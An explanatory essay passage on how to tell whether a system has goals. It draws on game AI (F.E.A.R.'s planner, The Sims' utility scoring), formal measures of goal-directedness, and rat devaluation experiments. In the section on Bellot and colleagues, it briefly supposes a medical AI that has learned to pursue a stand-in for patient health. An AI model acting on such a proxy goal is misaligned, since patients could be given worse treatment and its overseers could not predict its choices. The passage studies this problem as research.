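The simulation can catch a designer's mistakes. Suppose a designer carelessly adds a first branch to Attack with the subtasks GetInside, Reload, Shoot. The planner simulates Door and finds that Reload no longer works, because the guard is now inside. It backtracks and tries Window, which fails for the same reason. It then moves on to the next branch of Attack, so the guard doesn't walk into the room with an empty gun.

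*Killzone 2* had a simpler planner. *A hierarchically-layered multiplayer bot system for a first-person shooter* (Verweij, 2007), a thesis written at the studio during the game's development, reports that the planner did not simulate the effects of actions, because their exact results in the game were unpredictable. Designers could only tell it to store or delete particular facts. Such a planner could not catch the careless branch, because it has no simulated copy in which the guard is already inside. *Killzone 2* relied on designers to put the steps in a workable order and on replanning five times a second for each soldier.

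Every plan in *Killzone 2* began with a single compound task called "behave", which meant doing something useful in the current situation. The name is a good choice because it doesn't suggest an outcome that the soldier is trying to bring about.

### An action model without a goal

The toy guard's HTN planner has an action model, looks ahead and replans, but neither of its two tasks mentions TargetDead. Although the action table lists "target is dead" as an effect of Shoot, the planner never needs that effect.

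We can confirm this by changing what actions do, as Kenton and colleagues do in their adaptation test. Suppose the player puts on armour that stops bullets, and the designer updates the table so that Shoot no longer has any effect. The HTN planner still returns Reload, Door, Shoot. The planner from the first section, which starts from TargetDead, would switch to Door, Punch, which has a cost of 5.

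Suppose bullets work again but a level designer bricks up the door, and the table shows that Door no longer gets the guard inside. The HTN planner returns Reload, Window, Shoot, because Shoot requires the guard to be inside. It adapts to a changed effect when a later step depends on that effect. No step comes after Shoot, so the plan is the same whether or not the shot kills anyone.

This needn't be true of every HTN planner. According to *Social Impact*, task networks can also include goal tasks, which generalise the goals of planners like the one in *F.E.A.R.* If the designer replaced Attack with a goal task for TargetDead, the network would contain a statement of the outcome. We therefore have to look at a game's tasks, not just whether it uses HTN planning.

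### Changing the outcome but not the means

One can test any of these designs for retargetability by changing only the part that supposedly holds the goal and seeing whether the character's steps change to suit the new goal.

Choosing a new outcome is more informative when the existing actions could produce it but nobody has written a routine for it. In *No One Lives Forever 2*, a programmer could make a character go to sleep instead of working by giving Sleep a higher relevance. From outside this would look like a change of goal, but the program would only have switched to another routine that somebody had already written.

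For the toy guard, an example is the goal "gun is loaded and guard is inside." The planner that starts from a goal finds Reload, Door at a cost of 2. The HTN planner has no task that ends in that state. If we give it GetInside instead of Attack, it sends the guard through the door with an empty gun. To have the guard wait inside with a loaded gun, someone has to write a new method, even though the planner already has full descriptions of both actions.

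The completion test for the Work task in *No One Lives Forever 2* does not determine the character's steps either. If we rewrote the test so that the task counted as finished when he was asleep, he would still go to his desk and sit down. In *Halo 2*, designers can forbid whole groups of behaviours, so that a defensive character never charges and an aggressive one never tries to save itself. This changes how the character fights without any rewriting, but only by removing options from the tree. Designers can also assign a squad a new set of firing positions, which the same behaviours will use, so the soldiers can be given new target locations much as the ghosts can.

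The check measures more than how much rewriting is necessary, even though every program depends on means that somebody wrote. A goal-based planner can't use a window if Window isn't in its table. But once a programmer has described Reload and Door, the planner can combine them for an outcome the programmer never considered. The HTN planner needs a method for the combination, and the characters of *No One Lives Forever 2* needed a complete routine.

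## Utility systems: The Sims and scored actions

Isla's team decided against relevance scores for *Halo 2*, but other developers have built characters that rely almost entirely on them. These designs went by several names until about 2009. In *Improving AI Decision Modeling*, Mark quotes a review of 2009 trends that welcomed "utility-based" as a replacement for names such as "Goal-Based Architectures", which already had too many meanings.

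The name "utility" can mislead, because economists use it for how good a state of the world is, whereas most games use it for a number attached to an action. Dill describes this number as the output of a heuristic function, or rule of thumb, and notes that developers also call it a priority, a weight or a score.

### From considerations to a choice

Dave Mark, a game AI consultant, has been developing the Infinite Axis Utility System since 2012. His page of the same name describes its use in the online game *Guild Wars 2: Heart of Thorns*, where a designer could assemble a new character's behaviour from a shared stock in as little as seven minutes.

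A system of this kind scores an action in three steps.

1. It takes each fact that bears on the action, such as distance or ammunition, and scales it to a number between 0 and 1. Developers call these facts considerations.
2. It puts each number through a response curve, a function that converts the fact into how strongly it favours the action.
3. It multiplies the results.

The program then runs the highest-scoring action or picks one of the best, as Lewis describes for *Heart of Thorns* in *Choosing Effective Utility-Based Considerations*.

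The response curves let the same fact matter more in one situation than in another. *Towards utility based AI* (2017), a programmer's notes on Mark's talks, gives the example of an ice cream, which isn't very important in life but is important to somebody who is really hungry. A curve can be linear, quadratic or S-shaped. GDC Vault's *Improving AI Decision Modeling Through Utility Theory*, the summary of a conference talk, contrasts such curves with if/then rules, whose abrupt switch from yes to no often makes behaviour equally abrupt.

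The toy guard in the first section scored Door at 0.8 and Window at 0.4. Those scores could arise when the guard is outside with a loaded gun, right beside the door and 10 metres from the window.

| Consideration | Input x | Curve | Door | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | metres away, divided by 20 | 1 − x | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Exposure | share of the route open to the player's fire | 1 − x | 0.8 | 0.8 |
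| Failures | share of the last two tries that failed | (1 − x)³ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gun | 1 if loaded, 0 if empty | x | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Score (product) | | | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The guard pushes the door and it sticks. One of the last two tries now counts as a failure, so that row drops to 0.5³ = 0.125 and the score for Door falls to 0.1. The guard goes to the window. If it had pushed the door again and failed, both the row and the whole score would have dropped to 0, however good the other numbers were.

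A zero therefore works as a veto. *Heart of Thorns* uses vetoes to stop characters from trying to move while they are immobilised. In the toy guard's last row, the gun is empty, so Door and Window both score 0, which leaves Reload.

Multiplication puts actions with more considerations at a disadvantage, because each extra consideration can only lower the score. An action with five considerations at 0.9 each scores 0.59 and loses to an action with a single consideration at 0.6. Designers have to correct for this or keep it in mind.

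TargetDead does not appear in the table. The guard reloads before going in, as the planner's guard does, but this program has not compared a plan that costs 3 with one that costs 5. A designer who knew that guards should go in with loaded guns set up the scoring so that an unloaded gun rules out going in.

### How a Sim chooses

*The Sims* (2000) is a life simulation in which the player looks after a household of characters called Sims, who feed, wash and amuse themselves if left alone. As the video maker Mark Brown explains, each Sim has eight needs, or motives: hunger, hygiene, fun, energy, bladder, social, comfort and room. Each need has a value between −100 and 100 that drops steadily, and together these values make up the Sim's happiness. A high hunger value means the Sim is well fed.

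Each object stores the information about how it can satisfy a Sim's motives. Each action a Sim can take with an object has an advertisement, a set of numbers that roughly indicate how much the action can raise each motive. *"Find Best Action" Primitive* (Doornbos, 1997), a design note from the game's developer, Maxis, describes an early version of the procedure.

1. The program goes through the objects in the world and skips any that are occupied.
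2. For each interaction an object offers, it runs a check that can rule the interaction out for this Sim or adjust the advertisement to the Sim's personality.
3. It calculates the Sim's happiness now, then again with the advertised gains added. The difference is the score.
4. It divides the score by (attenuation × distance + 1), where attenuation is a number that sets how much distance matters.
5. It returns the interaction with the highest result.

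A Sim's happiness is roughly the average of its motives, except that each motive stops counting above a cutoff. Suppose a Sim had only two motives, hunger at −20 with a cutoff of 50 and fun at 30 with a cutoff of 40, and attenuation was 0.1.

| | Fridge | Television |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | hunger +40 | fun +50 |
| Happiness before | 5 | 5 |
| Happiness after | 25 | 10 |
| Gain | 20 | 5 |
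| Distance | 6 | 2 |
| Final score | 12.5 | 4.2 |

Watching television would raise fun to 80, but only the first 40 points count, so the Sim goes to the fridge. If the fridge were 40 steps away, its score would be 20 ÷ 5 = 4, and the Sim would watch television while still hungry.

In the released game, according to Brown, a Sim picks at random among the top scores. *The Sims 3* (2009) also used a weighted random choice, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its score:

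P(a) = exp(score(a) / T) / Σ exp(score(a′) / T)

The sum runs over all available actions, and T sets how random the choice is. With the scores above and T = 6, the Sim goes to the fridge 80% of the time. Halving T raises this to 94%.

### Scores that can turn out false

An advertisement is a forecast. If the fridge is empty and the Sim comes away as hungry as before, the forecast of 40 points was false. The toy guard's score for Door, by contrast, only specifies when the designer wants the guard to use the door. A score of 0.8 might make the guard dull or stupid, but nothing that happens at the door could show that the score was false, because it doesn't stand for any result.

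Doornbos's note suggests that the program may need a record of failed interactions, because otherwise their scores would stay the same and the Sim would probably keep choosing them. Evans reports in *Representing Personality Traits as Conditionals* that this happened in *The Sims 3*, where many bugs came from actions that were predicted to satisfy a motive but did not. The Sim kept repeating the same sequence, which exposed the problem.

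Even so, a Sim has more of the five candidate features than the utility guard. Its happiness calculation is a separate goal representation, and the Sim chooses by predicted outcome. It is also retargetable to some extent. A programmer can lower the cutoff for hunger to −100 without changing the fridge's code. Food then no longer adds to happiness, and the Sim goes to the television instead.

A player can get a similar result by feeding the Sim until its hunger passes the cutoff. This is a devaluation test, which makes an outcome worthless and checks whether the actions that produced it stop. The Sim passes this test, but it fails the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues if the fridge stops working and its advertisement stays the same.

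The forecast covers only one interaction at a time. Suppose a programmer replaced the toy guard's table of considerations with advertisements, and let only TargetDead count towards its happiness. Shoot would advertise a large gain, but Reload would advertise none, because reloading doesn't itself kill the target. The guard would therefore never load its gun. The designer could give Reload a gain of its own to make the guard reload, but that number would no longer be a forecast.

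Evans describes another problem with storing forecasts with types of action. If cooking breakfast puts a lonely Sim next to a friend, the score for cooking doesn't reflect this, because a designer set it in advance. Evans proposes that actions instead list the facts they make true, with separate rules linking facts to emotions. An honest character, for example, would have the rule that saying something false leads to shame. The program could then work out how the character would feel after each action, which would give the character an action model as well as a goal representation.

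Players didn't need any of this to see personalities in the game. *Notes from Matt Brown's (EA/Maxis) invited talk* records that Maxis removed a component that wasn't reliably getting the responses the developers wanted and used a random-number generator instead. People were just as happy to make up stories about the results.

### Agents and devices

An observer who can't read the code can do better than these players by checking how well different descriptions predict what a character does. The observer then ascribes a goal to a system to the extent that assuming the goal predicts the system's behaviour. The idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance, and Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned it into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*.

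They compare two families of description. A device maps its inputs directly to actions, and an agent acts to maximise some function. Let D be the probability that the device descriptions, taken together, give to the observed actions, and let A be the same for the agent descriptions. If the observer starts out undecided between the two, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

The test world is a grid with four coloured balloons and a triangle that moves up, down, left or right. A device chooses its move by looking up what is in front of it and which way it last went. There are 24 combinations of these, which allow about 10¹⁴ different lookup tables. An agent heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with some chance of a wrong move at each step. In the results below, a lower number means a better prediction.

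| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The numbers are negative logarithms, so the gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The detour to the blue balloon still counts as agency because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. Neither description fits the random mover well, and the calculation gives a 92% probability of a device mainly because agent and device are the only options.

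The result also depends on which goals the observer allows. One trajectory headed for the magenta balloon, then turned toward the green one. An agent model with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than the device model's 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal, the agent model's score improved to 30.3.

On this approach, a system can count as an agent without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which reacts to a board position and can play Go at a high level without search. It can be described in a few words as having the goal of winning at Go, whereas describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because it is about equally simple to describe as an agent or as a device.

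Kenton and colleagues object that the method works only on complicated behaviour. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its policy already has a very short description, and a goal can't make it shorter. They also object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so their pipe-blocking rock might pass for an agent. Xu and Rivera add in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) that Orseau and colleagues tried the method only in small gridworlds.

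### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a measure of degree called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is optimising a particular utility function than by guessing at random.

This requires a model of how something with that utility function would behave, including something that pursues it badly. For every level of expected utility that is possible in the environment, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it. These maximum entropy policies assume nothing about the system except how well it does. The measure then uses whichever of them best predicts the real policy π:

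MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π′ ranges over the maximum entropy policies for the utility function. The sum covers all the system's decisions, where d is the option it takes, s is what it observes and n is the number of options. E_π is the average over the system's actual behavior. The term log(1/n) is the score for guessing at random, and subtracting it keeps the result from falling below zero.

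When there is only one decision, each maximum entropy policy has this form:

π′(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of option d, and β measures how rational the behaviour is. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows, the policy chooses the best option more often.

The paper's example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let utility be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

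1. The model that fits best also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. This requires exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 0.8, so exp(2β) = 4 and β = log 2.
2. The average log probability that this model gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
3. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69.
4. MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options.

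The formula for the mouse is also the formula for the random choice in *The Sims 3*, with β in place of 1/T. A Sim that goes to the fridge 80% of the time and to the television otherwise gets the same 0.19 nats if its scores serve as the utility function. But the formula works with any scores. It would fit just as well if a designer had chosen 12.5 and 4.2 to send Sims to the kitchen more often, so a good fit doesn't show whether the scores are forecasts.

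MEG has several desirable properties. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting β halves. A system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. Larger problems allow higher scores because they can provide more evidence of goal-directedness. Less intuitively, a mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because a negative β predicts its behavior equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could give such a system a negative score instead.

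The measure also has trouble separating ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through some earlier state, the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome, provided we consider every possible utility function over each. For example, a mouse that can reach the cheese only by standing on a certain square will appear at least as goal-directed towards the square as towards the cheese.

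### Walking along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent up an extra square. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

One measurement of MEG used the real reward as the utility function. The other used a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicted the behaviour.

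One experiment made optimal policies worse by adding errors. At a 10% error rate, MEG was 2.4 for the real reward and 26.1 for the best function the search found. At 50%, the figures were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were close to zero.

The other experiment kept the policies optimal but made the task easier by extending the goal to more squares.

| Goal squares | Real reward | Best function found |
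|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When many policies would do well, an agent's success is weaker evidence that it is aiming at the goal, so the values in the first column mostly fall. The second column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal of only those squares predicts its route better than the real reward does.

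With a single goal square, the search found a function that predicted slightly worse than the real reward. A perfect search would have done at least as well as the real reward, but MacDermott and colleagues note that their search can get stuck and gives only a lower bound.

Together, the two experiments also suggest that the measure is sensitive to the kind of mistakes a system makes. An optimal agent scores 37.8 for the real reward, but an agent that errs one time in ten scores only 2.4. This is probably because the exponential formula makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward much rarer than those that lose little, whereas these agents were as likely to step towards the cliff as in any other wrong direction. Orseau and colleagues instead assume that all wrong moves are equally likely.

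### Same policy, same score

MEG depends on nothing about a system except its policy and environment. Suppose that the toy guard can attempt any of its five actions at each step, and that its utility function rewards TargetDead and subtracts a penalty for each action. A planner that works out Reload, Door, Shoot gets the maximum MEG for three decisions, 3 × log 5, or about 4.8 nats. The list of five rules gets the same score. The guard with three modes does too, as long as nobody blocks the door, which would leave it stuck.

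MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes a policy only under the conditions in which it was tested. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott's group suggests that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

They don't think the method of Kenton and colleagues is enough by itself, because a person has to decide which variables count as mechanisms. In the example of the mouse and its cheese, the method identifies the mouse as an agent only if the model includes mechanism variables, although the model without them describes the same situation. They also see some advantage in looking inside a system, because if researchers could reverse-engineer the algorithm in a neural network, they might find a goal that holds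 up when conditions change.

### A utility function for everything

A more basic difficulty is that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. Any deterministic policy (one that involves no chance) maximises a function that gives 1 point whenever the system does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The guard that pushes at a blocked door for ever would therefore count as perfectly pursuing the goal of pushing the door, and would score the full log 5 = 1.61 nats for every push.

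MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards variables that don't include the system's own actions, such as states of the world. For the guard, these could be whether it is inside, whether its gun is loaded and whether the target is dead. While the door is blocked, Window would get the guard inside, and the other four actions would change nothing. The best available hypothesis is that the guard wants to stay outside. This gives each of the four probability 1/4, so a push scores log(1/4) − log(1/5) = 0.22 nats.

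The score drops by more than four-fifths, which is an improvement, but the remaining score still supports a goal that no designer gave the guard. The score also depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. If the observer leaves out the one that the system's goal concerns, the score will be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that the system has none. Rajcic and Søgaard object to this kind of dependence on the observer.

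An alternative is to penalise complicated utility functions. Orseau and colleagues describe a version of their method in which every extra bit in a description halves its initial probability. A utility function that lists what the guard does in every situation is then no better than the list of rules itself.

Xu and Rivera note that the usual justification for modelling agents with utility functions comes from coherence theorems, under which anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. In a related argument from 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function if utility can depend on the whole history of the world. A robot that only ever twitches, for example, maximises a function that assigns the highest value to histories in which it twitches at exactly the moments it does. Coherence therefore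 doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour without an added assumption about what the utility function may depend on.

### Knowing the goal and not the next move

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an observer can know a system's goal and still be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions. They assume that the system maximises a known utility function according to its internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched the system.

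Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to make as many patients healthy as possible. The result also depends on which of two levels a patient's blood pressure is at. Suppose the AI will now treat people who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that the AI might have, and these models predict the following shares of healthy patients.

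| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone at level 1, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone at level 1, second model | 80% | 40% |

The two models agree on everything the observer has seen, including the outcome of each treatment for the original patients at each blood pressure. The observer therefore can't tell which model an AI has by watching it treat those patients, however long they watch. But an AI with the first model will give the new patients treatment 1, while an AI with the second will give them treatment 0.

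Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can still rule out a decision after a change of this kind. Ruling one out tends to be easier if the new condition was already common in the old environment. Watching the system in several environments also narrows the possibilities. But if the system's only information is that something has changed, and the observer has no information about how, past behaviour can't rule out any decision.

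The AI's behaviour is harder to predict when the observer is unsure of its goal, since it might have learned to pursue a stand-in for health. If the observer knows nothing about how the stand-in relates to health, past behaviour is again no help. If the observer knows that the stand-in indicates health for at least 90% of patients who are really healthy, the AI might still rate treatment 1 as much as 64 percentage points worse than treatment 0 for the new patients, compared with 40 points if the observer knew the goal exactly.

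The toy guard presents a simpler version of the same problem. Someone who watched it for fifty rounds in which the door opened freely might correctly conclude that its goal is TargetDead, but still not know whether it will climb in through the window when the door sticks. That depends on whether its table of actions includes Window.

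## The planner in F.E.A.R.

The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* work from such a table, and Orkin has published the name of every action in it. His studio kept the competing goals of *No One Lives Forever 2* but replaced their ready-made steps with a planner that works out the steps during play. The team called the design Goal-Oriented Action Planning. One motive was staffing, since according to Orkin the studio had a single AI programmer and many characters, and it would help if the characters could figure some things out for themselves.

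A state machine still moves the characters, but it has only three states. Goto moves a character to a location, Animate plays an animation, and UseSmartObject is a version of Animate that looks up the animation in the game's database. Orkin remarks that game characters only move around and play animations. A soldier taking cover, for example, goes to a spot and plays a ducking animation. The planner chooses the spot and the animation, so someone who read only the state machine would learn almost nothing about the soldier's goals.

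### Variables, goals and actions

The planner represents the world as a short, fixed array of variables. *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games* (Orkin, 2005) lists 17, such as TargetIsDead, WeaponLoaded and AtNode, which records the marked spot where the character is. A goal is a set of desired values for some of these variables. For example, KillEnemy requires TargetIsDead to be true and leaves the other 16 unset.

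Each of the 36 actions has preconditions, effects and a cost. The preconditions and effects use the same variables as the goals. Attack requires WeaponLoaded to be true and Reload makes it true, so the planner can put Reload before Attack although nobody wrote a rule connecting them. The scheme closely resembles STRIPS, a planner from 1970 that also describes actions by their preconditions and effects.

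Some conditions take too much computing time to keep in the array. For example, a character in danger should run away if there is a safe route and otherwise hunker down, but finding routes is slow. The action for running away therefore has a procedural precondition, which is code that looks for a safe path only when the planner considers that action.

Each character also has a working memory, where its sensors store what they detect. Three times a second, one sensor searches for places to hide or shoot from. The records remain after the character finishes what it was doing when it acquired them, so a soldier who has just killed one enemy can immediately look up who else is around.

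### Searching backwards from the goal

The planner finds its sequences with A*, an algorithm that game developers mostly use to find routes on a map. In the planner, the places on the map are states of the world, and the steps between them are actions. A* keeps a list of partial plans and always extends the one with the lowest value of f:

f = g + h

Here g is the cost of the actions already in the partial plan, and h is the estimated cost of the actions still needed. *F.E.A.R.* uses the number of unmet conditions as h.

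The planner searches backwards from the goal. Orkin explains why with the example of an unarmed character who could kill an enemy with a mounted laser, but only after turning on its generator. Searching forwards from the current situation would mean trying one action after another until the search happened to include the generator. Working backwards leads from the dead enemy to the laser, then to the laser's need for power, and then to the generator.

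The toy guard's array needs only three variables: whether the guard is inside, whether the gun is loaded and whether the target is dead. The guard starts outside with an empty gun.

| Partial plan | Conditions still unmet | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | target dead | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shoot | guard inside, gun loaded | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Punch | guard inside | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Door, Shoot | gun loaded | 2 | 1 | 3 |
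| Window, Shoot | gun loaded | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Reload, Door, Shoot | none | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Two actions would kill the target, so the planner starts a partial plan from each. It extends the Shoot plan first because that plan has the lower f value. Door and Window would both get the guard inside. Reload would load the gun, but it can't come directly before Shoot, because the guard has to be outside to reload and inside to shoot. The plan Door, Shoot still needs a loaded gun. Adding Reload at the front gives Reload, Door, Shoot, which meets every condition.

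The planner can stop there. Every action in the toy world costs at least 1 and meets at most one condition, so h never overestimates. Neither of the remaining partial plans can therefore end up costing less than 5.

Suppose the player blocks the door and the guard finds this out before doing anything. A note in working memory makes Door's procedural precondition fail, so the planner discards every sequence that contains Door. That leaves two sequences: Reload, Window, Shoot (cost 5) and Window, Punch (cost 7). The guard reloads and goes to the window.

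The planner chooses the plan with the lowest total cost, so the cost assigned to each action affects how soldiers behave. In Orkin's example, a soldier with a loaded gun can satisfy KillEnemy with Attack alone, or with GotoNode followed by AttackFromCover. If every action costs 1, the planner chooses Attack and the soldier shoots from wherever he is standing. The team wanted soldiers to look intelligent, so they raised the cost of Attack to 5. The two-step plan still costs 2, so the planner now chooses it whenever cover is available.

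None of the 17 variables records the soldier's own health, so the planner can't predict that he will be safer behind a crate. It predicts that both plans end with a dead target, then chooses between them using a number set by a designer. *F.E.A.R.* therefore has the third candidate feature, choice by predicted outcome, but its planner predicts less than a player would assume.

### A soldier, an assassin and a rat

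In *F.E.A.R.*, a character with no goals does nothing, even when the player is in plain view. Orkin starts with this case, then describes three characters that share two goals, Patrol and KillEnemy. The soldier walks through a warehouse until he sees the player, then opens fire. The assassin runs through the same warehouse under a cloaking device, clings to a wall, and drops down to attack with its fists when it spots the player. The rat patrols along the ground but never attacks.

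The three differ in their action sets, the lists of actions designers give each one. This is good evidence for a separate goal representation. The soldier and the assassin share the KillEnemy goal but take different steps, so the goal can't contain those steps. In *No One Lives Forever 2*, the same variety would have needed extra branches inside the goal.

The rat has the goal of killing the player, but the planner finds no action in the rat's set that would make TargetIsDead true, so the rat falls back on Patrol. An observer would probably say, wrongly, that it had no interest in the player. The toy guard whose table lacked Window likewise had a goal it could not reach.

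The demonstration gives less evidence about retargetability. The soldier pursues two outcomes with one action set, but the designers had both outcomes in mind when they wrote the actions. The flying drones come closer to an unplanned combination of actions. The team added them late in development by giving them a ghost's actions for moving through the air and a soldier's actions for shooting and taking up positions, so nobody had to write a separate routine for them.

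The planner also produced behaviour that the team had not intended. Soldiers who were too far from a grenade to be hurt turned their heads to watch it land. Their goal was EscapeDanger, but the actions for fleeing and flinching were invalid at that distance. LookAtDisturbance, which the team had meant for suspicious noises, was still available, and it satisfied the goal because its listed effect was to set DisturbanceExists to false.

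Looking at a grenade doesn't get anyone out of danger, so the name EscapeDanger overstated the stored condition, much as McDermott would have expected. But the condition did select the action, unlike the Work goal in the earlier game. The method seems to produce surprises of this kind. GDC Vault's *Goal-Oriented Action Planning*, a summary of a talk given ten years later, mentions that the makers of *Tomb Raider* had to debug planner behaviour that was often novel or unexpected.

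### The held door

In Orkin's best-known demonstration, the player holds a door shut with his body. A soldier tries the door, fails, kicks it, fails again, and dives through a window to attack. The 2005 paper divides this episode into smaller decisions, although the summary here makes it sound as if the planner had gone down a list of ways in.

1. KillEnemy is the most relevant goal, and the planner returns GotoTarget, Attack.
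2. The player shuts the door and blocks it. There is no longer a valid path, so GotoTarget is no longer valid either.
3. TraverseLink, the goal of getting through a particular opening, becomes the most relevant. The planner returns a single action, TraverseBlockedDoor, and the soldier kicks the door.
4. The door holds. Code attached to the action records in working memory that the door is impassable.
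5. KillEnemy is again the most relevant goal, and the planner again returns GotoTarget, Attack.
6. The path planner, which finds routes through the level, takes the record into account and sends the soldier round to the window. TraverseLink takes over once more for the dive.

The action planner returned the same two steps before and after the kick. Only the route changed, and a different search found it. The toy guard's planner compares Window with Door, but in *F.E.A.R.* the path planner makes that comparison. The program as a whole still replanned, which it could do because working memory kept a record of the failure.

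The kick, by contrast, served TraverseLink, a goal that doesn't involve the enemy. The soldier kicked the door because a closed door on his route made that goal relevant under rules the developers had written. Here *F.E.A.R.* was switching to whichever goal mattered most, as *No One Lives Forever 2* had done.

Designers also decide which goals a character has, and the planner never adds one. The array has only one slot for a target and one for a weapon, so a soldier with two guns who faces two enemies can't compare shooting the nearer enemy with the pistol to shooting the farther one with the rifle. Separate targeting and weapon systems choose one of each before the planner starts.

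TargetIsDead doesn't specify whose death would satisfy it. If the targeting system switches to somebody else, the goal in the array stays the same and the soldier goes after a different person. "This soldier's goal is to kill the player" is therefore true only of the two components working together.

### Why a rat presses a lever

Psychologists have had to answer the same question about animals, without a program to read. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend their 1990 position that an animal's action deserves an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it rests on a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that result. People readily give such explanations even for sunflowers turning towards the light, so Heyes and Dickinson want conditions under which one would have to withdraw them.

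*Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives almost the same criteria for goal-directed behaviour and specifies that the outcome should be desirable at the moment of choice.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested whether an outcome's present value matters. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. Adams and Dickinson then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the rest an aversion to the free food. When the lever was available again but produced nothing, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed it less than the others.

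The control rats had an aversion too, and a later test confirmed that it was about as strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The rats got no food during the test. This matters because a rat that pressed the lever and got a disgusting pellet could learn from that to stop. These rats had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

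*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a contingency test, which checks the other criterion. An animal first learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then delivers the same food whether or not it presses. The food is just as good, but pressing no longer affects whether the animal gets it, and the animal presses less.

A habit is supposed to fail such tests. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes habits as behaviours that an animal performs without the goal in memory, though they may still lead it there. The sight of the lever is enough to trigger the press. In *Investigating habits*, rats work less after devaluation if they have not trained far beyond the point of learning the task, and the usual view is that long practice turns actions into habits.

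Practice doesn't always have that effect. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity in an action sequence task*, Delamater reports that rats with 20 and 60 days of training on a sequence were equally goal-directed on an overall measure. Showing that an action is a habit also isn't straightforward, according to *Hierarchical Action Control*. An animal may keep responding because the experimenter changed the wrong thing.

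Heyes and Dickinson give an example of that mistake. A researcher might expect rats to have less desire for sugar water when they are thirsty than when they are hungry. If the rats' behaviour doesn't change, the researcher might conclude that no desire was involved. But their behaviour does change if they have previously had the chance to drink the sugar water and eat food pellets while thirsty.

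Pigeons provide a clearer failure. A pigeon will peck at a light that has always come before food. If the experimenter then cancels the food on any trial in which the pigeon pecks, the light stops signalling food and the pecking dies out. Once the pigeon stops pecking, the food returns, the light signals it again and the pecking resumes. One bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials. The pigeon starts pecking again because not pecking brought food, which makes no sense if it pecks because of what pecking achieves.

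### Two actions in a row

The toy guard has to reload before it can shoot. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats on a similar sequence of two actions. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the others had to do the reverse. The sequence earned water during training and then sugar water for one session. Immediately afterwards, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water.

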